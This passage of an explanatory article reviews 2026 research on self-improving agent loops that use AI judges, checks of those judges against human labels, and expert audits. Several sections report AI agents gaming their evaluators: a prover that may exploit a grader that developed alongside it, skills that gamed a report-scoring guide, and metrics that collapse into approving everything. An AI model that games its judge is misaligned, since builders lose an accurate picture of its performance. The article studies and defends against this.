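The strongest results come from coding, where executed tests measure success. On DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks, the best coder from this search passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a similar search with a fixed standard. But the held-out set had only 28 tasks, so the difference is two tasks (23 against 21). On Polyglot, which had 166 tasks, the coder passed 71.7%, compared with 69.9% for the fixed-standard search, a difference of three tasks. This search also used fewer tokens to find its Polyglot coder.

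It is also hard to give the reviewer much credit for the DeepSWE result. Iacob and colleagues compared each reviewer's verdicts during the search with the test results for the same code. The six earlier reviewers each accepted 82% to 100% of the failing code. Only the final reviewer rejected most of it, accepting 20.8%, but it also accepted only 35.0% of the passing code. About 83% of the code it accepted passed the tests, compared with 75% of all the code it judged.

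The search produced the winning coder before this reviewer took over, so the reviewer's verdicts can't have guided its creation, though they may have helped to pick it out of the archive later. The coder more likely benefited from sharing code with the reviewer. About 83% of the accepted code changes affected both roles or code that both used, so work on the reviewer could also improve the coder. The coder's lead was two tasks, which could also be luck.

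The reviewers' scores on the anchor rose with each of the three replacements before the winning coder appeared, from 0.03 to 0.22. But the reviewers treated new code much as before, approving almost all of it. A builder who watched only the anchor would have seen steady progress and missed this problem.

### Papers and proofs that only models graded

No test can grade a finished paper, so Iacob and colleagues used a panel of four model reviewers. The panel accepted 21.8% of papers from the baseline's best writer and 40.5% from the new search's best writer. The new search used about five times as many tokens as the baseline to find that writer, but it had already found one with a 38.8% acceptance rate after using roughly as many tokens as the baseline.

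One of the four reviewers came from the new search. Without it, the averages are 25.7% and 43.7%, so the gain does not depend on that reviewer. A more serious limit is that all four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which also wrote the papers, and no human reviewer read them. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average is a poor guide to how many deserved acceptance.

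Replacing the reviewer can still be worthwhile, because a frozen one may stop telling good work from bad, as in *J-Zero*. In a smaller experiment, a reviewer that stayed fixed for a whole run ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers.

The proof results are weaker. Three model graders scored proofs of 20 olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The best prover from the new search averaged 4.33, ahead of a hand-built system at 4.07. But one of the graders had developed alongside the new prover. Without that grader's scores, the new prover lost its lead, averaging 4.03 to the hand-built system's 4.08. That grader must have given the new prover's proofs about 4.9 on average, almost a point more than the other two did.

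That could mean the prover had learned to exploit its grader. But that grader matched human marks on a separate set of proofs better than the other two graders did, so it may have recognised good work that they missed. Human marks for the new proofs would show which explanation is right. The prover still scored higher than the one from the fixed-standard search, which scored 3.60 without the new grader, but with 20 problems the uncertainty in each score is about 0.4.

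### Teaching a reviewer to reject what it used to accept

The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and scored later reviewers by

½ × (share of good papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of the collected papers rejected)

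The first two terms come from the human decisions in the anchor. A reviewer that rejected everything would score ½, the same as one that accepted everything, so rejecting everything brings no advantage.

The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the search's two best writers. It was 80% accurate on the human-written papers, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer in the same run and 88% for the baseline reviewer. Half of the human-written papers had been accepted by people, so nearly all of the new reviewer's errors must have been rejections of papers that people had accepted.

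Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody had graded the AI-written ones. The rule assumes that the old reviewer was wrong to accept them. This assumption is risky. In coding, where the search used the same kind of pool, about 88% of the code that the second-to-last reviewer accepted had passed the tests. If all of it went into the pool, the final reviewer earned credit mainly for rejecting correct code, which may help explain why it was so harsh. A builder should add an accepted output to such a pool only after an external check has shown that it is bad.

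### Ten labelled items and an audit

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with far fewer labels. They use ten labelled items to develop a metric made of small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault. A search tries different combinations of detectors, favouring those that agree with the ten labels and whose detectors agree with one another on unlabelled outputs. A second loop uses the resulting metric to improve the agent's skills.

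A search that tries many metrics can find one that matches ten labels by luck. If each label is a pass or a fail, a metric that scores at random has a 1-in-1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so a search that tried 1,000 independent random metrics would have a 62% chance of finding at least one that did. Zhang and colleagues therefore audit the metric on a separate labelled set that the search never uses.

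In tests on programming, database queries and written reports, the agent achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same loop made when given correct answers or, for reports, the best available scoring guide. A figure above 100% is probably partly luck, but the range is impressive for so few labels.

Both safeguards mattered. When Zhang and colleagues removed the protections based on the labelled items, the metric collapsed into one that detected nothing useful. Agreement among detectors can't prevent this, since detectors that approve everything agree perfectly. In the report task, the agent developed skills that gamed the scoring guide even with the protections in place. An independent judge's evaluations revealed this, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the improved agent's reports to the originals in 77% of pairs, excluding ties, though that figure again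 depends on a model's judgment.

A strict test for changes to the judge will reject most of them. *Veritas* (2026) describes a program that writes checks for agent tasks and improves itself in the same way. It rejects any edit that names a particular task or benchmark, and keeps any other edit only if it improves agreement with official labels on separate validation tasks. It kept four edits over 32 rounds. *Reward Engine* (2026) adds a record of past failures. A repaired reward has to handle the counterexamples collected so far before it goes into use, much as programmers rerun old tests after fixing a bug.

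### Calling in experts when the judge falls behind

A fixed set of labels gets less useful as the agent changes, because the agent's new mistakes may not appear in it. In *VeriFine*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) deal with this by asking experts to mark the agent's latest outputs. Their agent is a driving model that plans a car's path and explains its reasoning in words. A judge scores the explanations, and those scores help select training examples and supply the reward.

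The program calls in experts when progress stalls or when the judge's scores stop matching an outside measure. It tracks

G = |ΔR − ΔP|

where ΔR is the change in the judge's reward and ΔP is the change in performance on a fixed set of 2,134 examples with human-written answers. If the reward rises by five points and performance by one, G is 4, a sign that the agent may be exploiting the judge.

The program then selects cases where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent, or where a mistake would matter most. Experts score them, and an AI agent revises the judge's scoring guide to match their scores. When revisions stop helping, the experts review the remaining disagreements along with the judge's reasons. They can correct the judge, clarify the guide or change their own scores. Two rounds of this process used 612 cases.

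Fresh test cases are needed because a judge can agree with humans on one set and fail on another. The first judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on the first set of test cases, but at only 0.07 on a later, harder set, where they were almost useless. After the next round of expert help, the correlation rose to 0.74. Improving the scoring guide while keeping Claude Opus 5 as the judge also raised the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.85.

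The driving model's reasoning score also rose, from 60.6 out of 100 to 67.3 with the first judge, 70.6 with the second and 71.6 with the third. Zhou and colleagues trained the model from the same starting point and for the same amount each time, so the later gains came from better judging and better-chosen examples. A separate model produced the scores by comparing the driving model's explanations with human-written ones, and its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores.

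A measure that involves no judge shows much less progress. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 2.139 metres to 2.177 in the first round, then fell to 2.117, about 1% below where it started. The reward did not include this distance, and a path can be safe without matching the human one, but the explanations still improved far more than the plans did.

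Human labels can be wrong, and a judge that has to match them may learn the annotators' mistakes. Letting experts revise their labels has advantages and risks. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts rechecked 30 claims where a model disagreed with the existing label, without knowing which verdict was the model's. They sided with the model on 28. On a different set of scientific claims, they sided with it on only 4 of the 10 cases they could resolve.

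In *VeriFine*, though, the experts read the judge's explanations before deciding whether to revise their scores. A persuasive explanation could sway them and raise agreement even if the judge was wrong. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by keeping the test labels fixed. Blind rechecking, as in *DeepFact*, would protect further. *APTER* (2026) describes another useful step, in which experts first decide what caused a disagreement. The agent's answer may really be bad, the guide or its underlying criteria may be flawed, or the judge may have misapplied the guide, which is the only one of these problems that retraining the judge would fix.

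### From checkable tasks to questions of taste

Even experts may disagree about which output is better on tasks such as creative writing. In a July 2025 technical report, the Chinese company Moonshot describes how its model Kimi K2 acts as its own critic on open-ended tasks, comparing its answers in pairs using written criteria. Moonshot also updates the critic with outside evidence from other tasks, whose answers a program can check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that Moonshot used explicit criteria both to create training data and to train the model.

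The hope is that the critic learns habits that apply to both kinds of task. Suppose it prefers a confident wrong solution to a hesitant correct one. On a mathematics problem, the known answer shows that this choice is wrong, and training weakens the preference for confidence. If the same preference affects how the critic judges essays, those judgments should improve too.

This could work for faults that appear in both kinds of task, such as favouring long answers. It is less likely to help with qualities that have no counterpart in mathematics, such as whether a joke is funny or a character is believable. The model may also learn to ignore confidence only when judging mathematics.

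Evidence from other judges gives little reason to expect skill at judging to transfer broadly. The Sonnet judge that Chen and colleagues tested could separate right from wrong answers to factual questions but did no better than chance on research mathematics. The first *VeriFine* judge failed when the driving situations became harder, even though the task was the same. If the skill doesn't always carry over between two checkable subjects, or from easy cases to hard ones, a builder shouldn't assume it carries over from mathematics to poetry.

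These judges did not receive Kimi K2's kind of training, so the evidence is indirect. A better test would train two copies of a critic, only one of them on checkable tasks, and have people compare their verdicts on essays and stories. An easier test would pair essays with more confident paraphrases and count how often the critic picks the paraphrase before and after the update. That would show whether the correction had carried over to one known bias, the preference for confident wording.

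Reference solutions can also be used to train a judge more directly. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) gives one copy of a model the correct solution and trains another copy, which doesn't see the solution, to make the same judgments. Extra computation helped more with the trained judge than with an untrained one. This approach also needs tasks with known solutions, so it doesn't show how to correct a judge on matters of taste.

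### Which errors the evidence can reveal

The four main approaches differ in how much outside evidence they need and when they use it.

| Approach | Outside evidence | When it is used | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iacob and colleagues | About 100 labelled examples per task | Before each replacement of the judge | New faults that the anchor doesn't contain |
| Kimi K2 | Tasks with checkable answers | During training | Poor taste on open-ended tasks |
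| Zhang and colleagues | Ten labelled items and a separate audit set | Throughout the search for a metric, then in the audit | Faults too rare to appear in either set |
| Zhou and colleagues | 612 expert-scored cases and a fixed set of 2,134 | When progress stalls or the judge's scores become unreliable | Faults that the experts also overlook |

Rarer faults take more labels to catch. If a fault appears in a share f of outputs, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs include none of it is (1 − f)ⁿ. A fault in 5% of outputs would be missing from a set of ten about 60% of the time, but from a set of 100 less than 1% of the time. A fault in one output in 1,000 would be missing from a set of 100 about 90% of the time.

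If the comparator rewards a fault too rare to appear in the old labelled set, a search can make that fault common. Reusing the old set won't reveal it, but once half of the agent's outputs have the fault, ten newly labelled outputs will almost certainly include an example. A few labels on the agent's latest work can therefore be more useful for catching exploitation than many on its early work.

A builder can't tell from the loop's own statistics when to collect those labels. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) explains that any figure calculated from a judge's verdicts leaves out the errors the judge can't detect. As an agent's errors shift towards ones the judge can't detect, the judge rejects fewer outputs and the agent's apparent accuracy improves or holds steady. The builder therefore has to label some accepted outputs at regular intervals, even when the statistics look good.

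In *who evaluates the evaluator*, a July 2026 essay, Iacob and colleagues accept that anchoring also limits the judge to what the labelled examples can measure. They suggest treating the anchor as a guardrail and adding other goals, such as rejecting outputs that fooled an earlier judge. Judging by their overly harsh code reviewer, the added goals need outside evidence too.
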